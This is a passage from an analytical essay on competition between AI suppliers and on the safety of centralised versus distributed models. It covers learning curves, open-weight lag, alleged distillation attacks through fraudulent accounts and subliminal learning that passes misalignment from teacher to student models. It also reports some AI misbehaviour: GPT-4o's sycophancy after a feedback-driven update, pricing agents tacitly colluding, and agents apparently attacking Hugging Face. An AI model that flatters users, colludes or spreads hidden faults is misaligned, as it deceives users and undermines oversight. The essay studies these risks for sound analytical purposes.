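Hagiu and Wright model an incumbent and an entrant that both learn from their customers in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020; published in the RAND Journal of Economics in 2023). Each firm's product has a basic value, s, plus a value from learning, f, which grows with past sales until it reaches a ceiling. In each period the firms set prices, and the better offer wins all the customers. Either firm may sell at a loss to gain experience.

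To find the winner, one calculates the average value of each firm's learning over all future periods, on the assumption that it wins every one:

A = (1 − δ) × (f₀ + δf₁ + δ²f₂ + …)

Here f₀ is the value of the firm's learning now, f₁ is its value after one more period of sales, and so on. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, makes later periods count for less. The entrant wins if its s + A is at least as large as the incumbent's.

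Suppose two suppliers of hotel assistants have the same basic value. The incumbent has learned all it can, while the entrant starts with nothing but has a better learning method:

| | Now | After 1 period | After 2 periods | After 3 or more | A if δ = 0.90 | A if δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Entrant | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 9.76 | 10.84 |

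With δ at 0.90, the incumbent narrowly keeps its customers. With δ at 0.95, the entrant takes all of them. It starts with no data, but its future profits justify selling cheaply while it learns. If the entrant's learning stopped at 10, as the incumbent's does, it would lose in both cases unless it offered a better basic product. A head start in data therefore protects an incumbent against a rival that learns in the same way, but may not protect it against one with a better algorithm. Oak Lab, for example, hopes to build a model that learns from far fewer examples.

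When all the learning is within-user, the condition for winning is the same, but the winner earns less. An assistant becomes more expensive to replace as it learns a hotel chain's refund rules and regular guests, and a chain that knows this can demand a better price at the start. Hagiu and Wright point out in *Is knowledge power?* that this learning protects the supplier's existing business but gives it no advantage with a chain that has never used the assistant.

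They think the two kinds of learning protect an incumbent most when combined. A chain that expects to stay with one supplier will want the one other hotels will choose, because their experience will improve its assistant. If everyone expects the incumbent to stay ahead, it can keep winning even when a rival would serve them all better. In the model this can happen even if the products are free. A chain that keeps its own tests, records and practice environments, as Nadella advises, can take much of the within-user learning to a new supplier and has less reason to worry about what other hotels choose.

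Hagiu and Wright nevertheless conclude in *Data-enabled learning* (2021) that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary network effects, such as those of a telephone network. Speech recognition shows one way a lead can disappear. Nuance's Dragon software used to learn each user's voice, growing more accurate the longer that person used it. Researchers then used existing databases to train systems that could understand a new speaker with little or no practice, and many companies could offer the same service.

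The model leaves out two things that matter for AI. It assumes that one firm gets every customer in each period, but a real hotel chain can send its bookings to one supplier and its complaints to another. It also assumes that a rival can't learn by querying the leader's product.

### What three times the experience is worth

How much protection a supplier gets from across-user learning depends on how steeply its errors fall as experience grows. A simple formula for illustration is

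error = a × N^(−b)

where N is the amount of experience, a is a constant and b measures how quickly errors fall. If one supplier has three times as much experience as another, its error rate is 3^(−b) times the rival's. With b at 0.1 that is 0.90, or about 10% fewer errors. With b at 0.5 it is 0.58, or about 42% fewer.

Suppose an assistant starts with 100 errors in every 1,000 cases:

| Experience, compared with the start | Errors per 1,000 cases if b = 0.1 | Errors per 1,000 cases if b = 0.5 |
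|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 58 |
| 10 | 79 | 32 |
| 100 | 63 | 10 |

A supplier needs four times the experience to halve its errors if b is 0.5, but 1,024 times if b is 0.1. If b is 0.1, a supplier with three times its rival's experience has a slightly better product, but the rival could easily outweigh that advantage with a lower price or a better underlying model.

Even when b is 0.5, the difference that customers notice can shrink. When the rival makes 100 errors per 1,000 cases, the leader makes 58. After both have gathered 100 times as much experience, the rival makes 10 and the leader about 6. The leader still makes 42% fewer errors, but the gap has fallen from 42 errors to 4. To extend its lead, the leader needs either customers who care about those last few errors or a growing share of the total experience.

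Some customers do care about the last gains in accuracy. Hagiu and Wright give the example of Mobileye, whose driver-assistance systems warn drivers of collisions. Such a system might reach 90% accuracy with a moderate amount of driving and need much more to reach 99.99%, but people can't trust it with their lives without those last few points. A hotel's booking assistant may be good enough long before that. The leader's extra experience is more likely to matter for the rare letters about a guest who has died, since mistakes there do more harm and small suppliers see few examples.

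The formula also gives a smaller supplier's lag in time. If both suppliers' total experience doubles every six months, a rival with a third of the leader's experience will reach the leader's present level in about nine and a half months, whatever the value of b. If the market stops growing and both collect data at a constant rate, the delay gets longer. After two years of collecting at a third of the leader's rate, the rival needs another four years to reach the leader's total at that point. Fast growth therefore helps followers, and a lead in experience could become harder to close as the market matures.

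### Evidence from web search

Nobody has published a reliable value of b for AI systems that learn from their deployed copies. Web search is a useful comparison, because Google has far more users than Microsoft's Bing and both learn from what people click.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with desktop internet users in the United States for *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. They made some Google users actively choose a search engine, paid others to use Bing for two weeks, and changed the default to Bing for another group. They used the results to estimate how much of Google's market share came from switching costs, beliefs about quality and inattention.

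Making people choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. But 33% of those who accepted payment to try Bing preferred to keep using it after forming a better opinion of its quality. The researchers estimate in their ProMarket summary that about a third of users don't think at all about which search engine they prefer.

In their model, correcting beliefs and removing obstacles to choice would add 15 percentage points to Bing's share. In a revised version of the study, Allcott and colleagues (2026) say that eliminating such frictions would double Bing's share.

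Allcott and colleagues used Microsoft's search logs to estimate how much additional data improves the relevance of results. They concluded that giving Microsoft access to Google's records of queries and clicks might have only a limited effect on market shares. Much of Google's lead in users therefore seems to come from habit and from beliefs that change when people try the alternative. A supplier of AI models could keep a large share for the same reasons, so a large share alone would not show that it had a better learning loop.

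Another study of search suggests a larger role for data. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, used data from Yahoo! and found that a system learns more efficiently across users when it has more information about each one. A system may therefore learn more from searches by users with long histories than from the same number of searches by strangers. Researchers who count only searches could underestimate a large supplier's advantage. An AI assistant that works with the same people for months would collect such histories.

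These findings from search apply only partly to AI models. Bing already had an enormous amount of data, so it was probably on the flat part of its learning curve, where more data adds little. A model that is just starting to learn a profession could be on the steep part. A click also gives quick feedback on a short list of links, while an assistant may work for hours on a task whose success nobody can judge until later. Experience of such work may be more valuable because it is harder to get elsewhere, but it is also harder to learn from. Ribera Martínez (2026) argues that reinforcement learning, changes in models' behaviour over time and the differences between across-user and within-user learning give markets built on language models "fundamentally different competitive dynamics" from those of older platforms. The search evidence mainly suggests that more data may be worth little to a supplier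 that already has a lot.

### How quickly open-weight models catch up

How far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones is a rough measure of how long a leading supplier can stay ahead. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that this lag had averaged four months since January. Epoch had earlier found an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

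The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the index. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the resamples.

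That test is generous, and when Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average delay grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released with open weights in April 2026, illustrates the difference. It scored 151.6, above the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from that November. Given the margin of error, K2.6 might be as good as Gemini 3 Pro.

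Open models were 8 points behind on average (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other measurements give longer delays. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, from October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot practise on, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It warns that some private tests may exaggerate the gap because the testers run Chinese models through other companies' services, which can make the models perform worse.

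The choice of measure matters too, because an open model can reach a given level only a few months after a closed one and still be well behind the leader. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (June 2026), yaroslavvb compared models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60.

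Moonshot, Z.ai and the other developers of open models have far fewer ways to collect experience than a supplier that serves all its users itself, because they do not see what people do with downloaded copies. If pooled experience were already decisive, they should be falling steadily further behind. The increase in their lag from three months to four might be the start of this, but it is small, and a growing difference in computing power could also produce it. Since the leading models are mostly frozen, the figures do not measure how open models would fare against a true central learner.

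A lead of a few months can still be worth a great deal. Interconnects argues that open models are always catching up because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, although it expects open models to stay close in coding. Dylan Patel, the founder of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, made a similar point when he said that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen during 2025 from well below 40% to more than 60%, even though rivals had improved and there were more Chinese open models than ever.

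### Customers who use several suppliers

Dylan Patel also gave an example of a lead that did not last. At the end of 2024, GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, took nearly all the revenue in its market, about $500 million a year. A year later the market had grown to $5–6 billion a year and Copilot's share had fallen below 25%. Its revenue had roughly doubled, but Anthropic's Claude Code and Cursor were earning about as much.

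Copilot had the most users at the start, and Microsoft owns GitHub, where many programmers store their code, but neither advantage kept rivals out. Nadella replied that he would rather have a moderate share of a much larger market, and that Microsoft had "no birthright" to win. The figures, which are SemiAnalysis's estimates, are good evidence that an early lead in customers is not enough to stay ahead. They do not show how much Microsoft had learned from Copilot's users, or what would happen if a product used all its usage data to improve its model's weights, as Cursor now tries to do.

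Software that sits between the customer and the models makes switching easier. Copilot has an "auto" setting that chooses a model for each request. Nadella described a plan to offer coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others in one subscription. A programmer could give the same task to several agents and compare their work, so an agent that fell behind would quickly lose requests.

Price gives customers another reason to divide their work. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the head of the software company Kong says use of open-weight models surged in the spring because flagship models had become too expensive. Mozilla's chief technology officer says cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the open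 models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

These are the views of executives and analysts, and figures for actual use are harder to interpret. Several Chinese models are among the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, but most people who use Claude don't reach it through OpenRouter. Its rankings are therefore better evidence about customers who already like to switch than about the whole market.

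Dividing the work among suppliers also divides the experience. If a hotel chain sends its easy cases to a cheap open model and its hard ones to a leading supplier, the leader loses most of the volume but keeps the cases it can learn most from. The company that runs the router sees both and can use them to train its own model, as Cursor did when it built Composer on an open base. Pooled experience might then give a lasting lead to the maker of the product rather than the maker of the underlying model. Nadella told Patel that a company that wins in the software around the model would have the data to start making models itself. But he thought the argument could be made both ways, and that it was not yet clear whether the value would go to the model or to the software.

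### Rivals that train on a model's answers

A competitor can also question a model to acquire some of what it has learned. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale, in breach of its terms of service. Anthropic says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

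The alleged campaigns concentrated on what Claude did best, such as writing code, using software tools and reasoning through multi-step tasks. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would make good training material, and to grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

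If this account is right, a rival can start copying an improvement the day after its release. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. But the company is reporting on its own competitors, and it uses the episode to argue for restrictions on chip exports. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, treats the claims as accusations and places them in a long dispute about what counts as fraud and what is normal industry practice.

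How much such copying helps is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude. Developers have used about 4 billion tokens to distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, scored 94.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3%. On difficult science questions it scored 62.1% against R1's 71.5%, so mathematics apparently transfers better than broad scientific knowledge.

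Epoch tentatively estimates that distillation can let a laboratory get several times more out of its computing power. Distillation will not reproduce all of the original model's abilities, partly because a model that has to reason in many settings also needs its own reinforcement learning. Distilled models may also do well on familiar benchmarks but less well elsewhere.

Rare cases should be harder to copy because a rival must first think to ask about them. It knows it needs examples of good code and can request 10,000 of them, but it may not think to ask how the leader's assistant answers a relative's letter about a dead guest's bill. A central learner's most distinctive knowledge would be of situations its competitors had never met. They could extract it only by guessing what to ask or by sending enormous numbers of varied requests, which would also make them easier to detect.

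### What could preserve a lead

Computing power is probably the strongest protection for a leader. Epoch reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind the GLM models) combined. AI laboratories use most of their computing budget for experiments, so a richer company can try more ideas as well as train larger models. If distillation tripled what a poorer rival could achieve with its computing power, a leader with ten times as much would still have a more than threefold advantage.

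Epoch doubts that poorer laboratories can close the rest of the gap by inventing better methods or copying the leaders' methods. The large companies also employ excellent researchers and can copy ideas from open models. Even a laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved on. Epoch adds that the leaders may be able to use their best models to speed up their own research. Such a lead could grow quickly, but it would come from work inside the company and would not depend on customers' experience.

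Exclusive data can protect a supplier where nobody else has a good substitute. A large company does not automatically have the right kind. Google holds a vast number of emails and calendar entries, but the founder of x.ai, which made an assistant for arranging meetings, said that none of them showed how people respond when an AI agent negotiates with them. Only a company that had deployed such an agent would have those replies. The improvements a supplier makes with its data must also be hard to see from outside. Hagiu and Wright note that rivals can copy a visible design feature without the data behind it, but cannot observe how a firm has learned to assign difficult calls in its call centre.

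Data also lose value as the world changes. If the hotel chain replaces its booking system, records of how to use the old one may mislead a model. A supplier whose data go out of date quickly can stay ahead only if it keeps its customers.

Contracts can help a leading supplier by forbidding customers to train competing models on its answers and by giving it the right to learn from their work. Anthropic's experience suggests that the ban is hard to enforce. The company describes networks that replace each account it closes, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The right to learn from customers is easier to enforce, since the supplier already receives their requests, but large customers may refuse to grant it.

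A contract can also give another company access to the leader's model. Nadella said that Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's models for seven more years and could train them further on its own data. So even if OpenAI built the model with the most experience, Microsoft could sell products based on it.

The surest way to stop rivals from querying a model is not to release it. Google already keeps some models internal, and Anthropic offers its least restricted Mythos models only to approved organisations. But a supplier that withheld its best model would protect the knowledge in it and learn nothing from customers' work with it. Under Dean's design, the supplier could keep the large model private and gather experience through its smaller distilled versions, which would be the only models rivals could query.

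### How to tell whether a learning loop is pulling away

Only the supplier can run the most direct test. It would train three versions of a model with the same method and computing power, using a ninth, a third and all of its pooled experience, and then test them on new cases from customers' work. If errors fell by about 10% each time the experience tripled, b would be about 0.1, and the data alone would give the supplier little advantage over rivals. If errors fell by 42%, b would be about 0.5. The supplier would also need to check whether the gain continued at the largest amounts of data, because large early gains may shrink as data grows.

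Outsiders could measure how long rivals take to match the leader on private tests made from recent work, and compare jobs in which the leader has far more experience than its rivals with jobs in which it does not. More computing power or a better basic algorithm would tend to lengthen the delay in both kinds of job, while a learning loop would lengthen it mainly where the leader had the extra experience. Patel's argument would have strong support if rivals took four months to match the leader's coding this year, eight next year and sixteen the year after, while the delay stayed at four months in work that few customers gave to any AI system.

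## Which arrangement fails more safely?

If one supplier's learning loop did put it far ahead of its competitors, much of the economy might come to depend on copies of a single model, and one fault could reach every customer on the same day. With many separate models, failures would be more frequent, but the damage from each would usually stay with one owner. Today's models share some faults, which weakens this protection.

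### One failure or ten at once

Suppose ten hotel chains each use an AI assistant, and each assistant has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the assistants are separate and fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.0956,

or about 9.6%. The chance that all ten fail is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If the chains use ten copies of one system, and the fault lies in something the copies share, there is a 1% chance that all ten fail and a 99% chance that none does.

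| Arrangement | At least one fails | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent systems | 9.6% | Almost never |
| Ten copies of one system | 1% | 1% |
| Ten separate systems with half their risk in common | 5.4% | 0.5% |

In the last row, half of each assistant's risk comes from a flaw that all ten share, such as a mistake in a base model they were built on. The average number of failures is one every ten years in every row, and the rows differ only in how the failures cluster.

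The safer arrangement depends on the kind of failure. If one hotel chain's assistant loses its bookings, guests can stay elsewhere while the chain repairs it. If all ten chains lose their bookings on the same night, nobody has a spare system or enough staff to help, so the harm is probably much more than ten times as great. Independent systems are safer in that case because they are less likely to fail together. But a model that gives a terrorist usable instructions for a biological weapon may do nearly all its harm the first time. Such a disaster is almost ten times as likely with ten independent models as with ten copies of one.

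Copies do not always fail together. A bad update affects all of them at once, but a mistake that only an unusual request triggers may affect one hotel this month and another next year. The second row describes faults that affect every copy at once.

The table also gives every system the same 1% risk, but a central supplier with more money and more experience of rare cases might reduce its risk to 0.1%. Its customers would then be safer on both measures than those in the last row. Distributed systems keep their large advantage against simultaneous failure only if they are close to independent.

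### Separate models that make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models give the same wrong answer. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both got wrong, since two good models will naturally agree on right answers.

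When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong options would have produced agreement 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did highly accurate models from different companies. If two hotel chains each buy the best model they can find, from different suppliers, the models' errors may therefore be less independent than the chains expect.

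Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But a few pairs of models agreed surprisingly often. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A buyer cannot always tell from two products' names how much they have in common.

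The 60% figure covers only cases where both models are wrong, so it is not the chance that two deployed systems fail together. But it does show why one model can be a poor check on another. Suppose a hotel's assistant gives 100 wrong answers, and a second model that checks them is wrong about 50 of the same questions. If the two models give the same wrong answer to 60% of those 50 questions, 30 errors pass the check, compared with about 17 at the random rate. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated the models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

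They also simulated 20 employers, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. If all 20 had used one model in the same way, they would have interviewed the same people and left out 75%. Using different models therefore helped a great deal, but much less than full independence would have. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuited to the job, so a sensible employer would have turned them down anyway.

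This experiment tests an older argument about "algorithmic monoculture", a term borrowed from farming, where one disease can ruin a region that grows a single crop. Critics whose work Kim and colleagues review fear that an applicant rejected by one employer's algorithm won't be able to get a job anywhere, because the other employers use the same algorithm. Employers can also lose when their choices are correlated. However, Peng and Garg argued in 2024 that monoculture can help applicants on average, because employers still fill about as many jobs and the applicants the algorithm favours can choose the best of several offers. Both effects can occur at once, so applicants may do better on average while some are shut out completely.

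*Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes a broader convergence in machine learning, in which deep learning pushed other methods aside from about 2015 and transformers then replaced separate designs for language and images. Fishman and Hancox-Li worry that fewer models will serve more kinds of work and that researchers will neglect alternatives. On this view, a thousand separately owned transformers could still share weaknesses, although a shared design is a much looser connection than shared weights.

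The evidence of convergence is more disputed for questions without a right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. The average similarity between answers from different models was 71% to 82%. Asked to describe some iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

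Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that these scores lacked a fair comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. In their tests, 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues treated as convergence. Pairs in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Nobody has yet collected matching answers from people, who might also repeat each other. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that different prompts made the models' answers more varied.

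Kim and colleagues found that separately owned models make matching errors, so these models cannot be treated as independent. Those errors are more relevant to whether models share dangerous faults than a shared taste in metaphors or advertising copy, which is weak evidence of such faults.

### How a parent's faults reach its offshoots

The small models in Dean's design would learn directly from the central model, so they could pick up its faults along with its skills. This might happen even if a supplier removed every bad example from the training text.

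Cloud and colleagues showed why in 2025, when they discovered what they called subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the main experiment and repeat its design with other traits:

1. The researchers put an instruction in the teacher model's prompt, such as that it loves owls.
2. They have the teacher write sequences of numbers.
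3. They remove any output that refers to the trait.
4. They fine-tune a student on what remains. The student begins as a copy of the same base model, without the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student what its favourite animal is.

A student model fine-tuned only on numbers generated by a teacher model develops the teacher's preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with computer code and written reasoning. Students could also pick up harmful behaviour from a teacher that had it.

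Blank and colleagues explain this through the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The instruction about owls shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the sequences it writes. The student, a copy of the same model, develops a similar shift when trained to imitate those sequences, and this makes it more likely to answer "owl" when asked about animals. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher, almost none of the preference reached the student. A different model represents owls differently, so the same sequences should have little effect on it.

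Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested a trait closer to a real safety failure than a liking for owls. They trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to give bad answers on medicine or sport. They then used this version as a teacher for the original model, the student, which learned from it on ordinary requests in many subjects. In the experiments where the student trained on the teacher's own replies, another model first removed the harmful ones.

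Before this training, 6.7% of the student's answers on the test were misaligned, meaning coherent but unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful, compared with 83.3% of the teacher's. The student's rate rose to 57.6% when it learned from text the teacher had written, and to 71.5% when it also learned from the teacher's full probabilities. The rate was 67.2% with on-policy distillation, which uses only the student's own text.

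The training requests made a large difference. When the researchers used mathematics problems instead, the rates were between 24% and 32%, despite about six times as many examples. Even when the student trained on the correct solutions supplied with the problems, learning the misaligned teacher's probabilities for those solutions raised the rate to about 22%. A supplier therefore has to check the teacher as well as the text. The effect can also help a supplier. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher, the students' behaviour returned almost to normal.

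All the students in that study started from the same base model as their teachers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a shared base as a condition of the original effect, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it is not strictly necessary. In their tests with number sequences, a student passed if it gave a target animal a higher probability than any student in a control group did. With a shared base, 97% of students passed, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% passed, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

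On-policy distillation was less selective, passing a preference for bears between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In the closest comparison, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. Much of the preference seems to have passed through the probabilities for animal names, which the student model can learn from even when no animal appears in the text.

In Dean's design, the supplier would probably distil the small deployed model using the central model's probabilities, which can pass a preference to a model of a different size. The need for a shared base may therefore not protect the small model, even though it cannot start from the same weights as the much larger central model.

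The strength of the effect varies with the conditions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a student's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but only to 12.9% without one. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the student's weights instead of a small added set. Tang and colleagues later produced it by training all the weights of a smaller model, so the size and type of model may matter. Most of this work tests preferences for animals, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that many of the tests cannot show whether a student has acquired a preference or merely become more likely to mention the animal.

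Models with different owners still start with the same faults if they were fine-tuned from the same base. A company that trains its model on a rival model's answers may import faults too. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between unrelated model families through ordinary prose, even after filtering. To judge how independent a group of models is, one has to know which models they were built from or trained on, as well as who owns them.

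### A bad update and a quick repair

A central model can also pick up a fault from its users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ChatGPT then used. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI said this could raise safety concerns, including about mental health.

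The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI had given too much weight to the "thumbs up" that users could click after an answer. In its first explanation, quoted by Simon Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People often like agreement when they receive it, just as hotel guests would like an assistant that granted every refund.

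OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. By the next day it had restored the earlier version for all free users, and it expected to finish for paying users within hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). One company had changed the model these people used and reversed the change four days later. Repairing 10,000 separately owned models would have taken much longer, though a fault in one owner's training would not have reached the others.

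The repair was quick because the fault was obvious enough for the public to notice within days and OpenAI still had a good earlier version. If an assistant had slightly overstated the safety of a common medicine, users might not have complained for months. By then, a central learner would have learned many useful things since its last safe version, and reverting to it would lose them.

OpenAI prepared and released the GPT-4o update as a fixed version, so the model wasn't a continual learner in the full sense. A model that learned from clicks every day could drift towards flattery in small steps, and nobody could trace the change to a particular release.

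### Testing a model that keeps changing

Willison (2025) noted in a second post that, by early May 2025, ChatGPT's GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. A safety test from its first month therefore covered a model that ChatGPT's users no longer had. If a supplier released a new model every hour, as Dean suggested it might, an outside test that took a week would finish after 168 newer versions had been released.

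The number of test cases is a problem even without outside testers. To be 95% confident that a model makes a given serious mistake less than once in *m* cases, a tester needs about 3*m* cases in a row without that mistake. If the limit is one in 10,000, that is about 30,000 cases. A central learner that did a thousand kinds of work would need that many for each kind, or about 30 million for every version. A computer might run them overnight, but the answers also have to be judged, and a language model used as the judge may miss mistakes that it would make itself.

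More releases also mean more chances to miss a fault. Suppose one release in a thousand contains a serious fault that the tests do not catch. The chance of at least one such release in a year is about 5% with weekly releases, 31% with daily releases and almost 100% with hourly ones. Smaller updates may each carry less risk, but the yearly risk would still rise unless the risk per update fell as fast as the number of updates rose.

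One answer is to freeze the deployed models while the central learner continues to learn in private. Test results then apply to exactly what customers use until the next release. But customers wait longer for improvements. With weekly releases, about 35 of the 10,000 hotels in the earlier example could receive a letter about a dead guest's bill before the assistant learned to answer such letters properly. Freezing helps only if each new version passes its tests before release, and a commercial supplier will be under pressure to keep those tests short.

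Staged updates limit how many people a bad version reaches. The supplier might send a new version to 100 of the 10,000 hotels for a day, then to the rest if nothing goes wrong. Those 100 hotels handle 5,000 cases a day, so a fault that affects one case in a thousand would appear about five times, and someone would probably notice it. A fault in answering the letters about dead guests would appear about once in 20 days, so a one-day trial would usually miss it. Flattery would also be hard to catch, because guests in the trial might give the worse version higher ratings.

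Repeated tests can track a model that drifts, but only if each version is compared with a fixed standard. Suppose an assistant handles 90% of cases correctly and loses a tenth of a percentage point every day. A test of 1,000 cases has a margin of error of about two points, so comparing each version with the previous day's would not reveal the decline, even though the assistant would fall to 80% after 100 days. A supplier that kept the original version and compared each new one with it would see the decline within a few weeks. The supplier would also have to keep writing new test questions, since a model that learned from everything might learn the old ones.

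A supplier or a cautious customer could also keep an older or unrelated model ready as a replacement. This would give the centralised design some of the independence of a distributed one. Maintaining a rarely used model costs money, and the replacement would lack whatever the main model had learned recently. For a hospital or a payment system, the expense may be worthwhile, provided that the two models come from different base models.

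Models that learn separately have to be tested separately. If 10,000 hotels each had a model that learned from its own guests, there would be 10,000 changing models, and most of the hotels would have nobody to test theirs. With a central model, one good set of tests covers every copy.

### Copies without repairs and groups without tests

When the developer of an open model finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but each owner has to install it. If 10,000 hotels ran the faulty model and half of the remaining users replaced it each month, about 156 hotels would still be using it after six months. Some owners would never hear of the correction. Others would have fine-tuned the old weights, and would need to repeat that work on the new ones and test the result. Meanwhile, attackers would have learned from the announcement what to look for.

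One advantage of slow installation is that if a correction is itself faulty, most owners will still have the old version when the first ones discover the fault. Distributed owners get the benefit of staged updates without planning them, but the delay also leaves known faults in place.

A second danger arises when agents with different owners deal with one another. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general intelligence might first appear in a network of limited agents instead of a single model. In their example, one agent divides up the work on a financial report. A second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse them. Together they can do a job that none could do alone. A developer who tested each agent separately might not notice that the group could do this.

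A group of agents may also do harm that testing each one separately would not reveal. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high by observing the market, without communicating. Three hotels in one town could each install a pricing agent that had passed every test. If each agent learned that cutting its price led the other two to cut theirs, all three might settle on high prices, although nobody had instructed them to collude. It would be hard to say which owner was responsible.

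Testing every group of agents in advance is almost impossible. With 100 different agents, there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Different tasks and updates to the agents add more cases to test.

Agents from a single developer can also cause trouble together. In July 2026, OpenAI found that a large group of its own agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Agents built on the same model may find it easier to coordinate, and they are likely to share any tendency to misbehave. But a central developer can at least test its agents in groups, and it has access to all of them if something goes wrong.

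Tomašev and colleagues propose letting agents trade and cooperate inside a controlled market. Circuit breakers would slow or stop activity if, for example, transactions suddenly multiplied. Each agent would have an identity linked to a legal owner, and a tamper-proof record would let investigators trace a harmful result to the decision that caused it. Agents would need new safety certificates periodically as tests improved. An authorised person could stop an agent and any tasks it had passed to others.

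These researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, think such a system might be easier to govern than a single powerful model, because outsiders can observe messages and payments between agents more easily than the processes inside one network. Their paper proposes the market but reports no trial of it. They also acknowledge several drawbacks. Agents that have little contact with the outside world are safer but less useful, and human supervisors may be unable to keep up with the number of decisions. Safety checks also make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless owners could undercut careful ones unless customers would pay more for certified agents.

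Most of these measures also need an authority that every participant must obey. Someone has to run the register of identities, set the limits for the circuit breakers and decide when trading may resume. The models could have thousands of owners and still depend on one market operator, whose mistake could halt them all.

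## Who can direct, change and cut off deployed models

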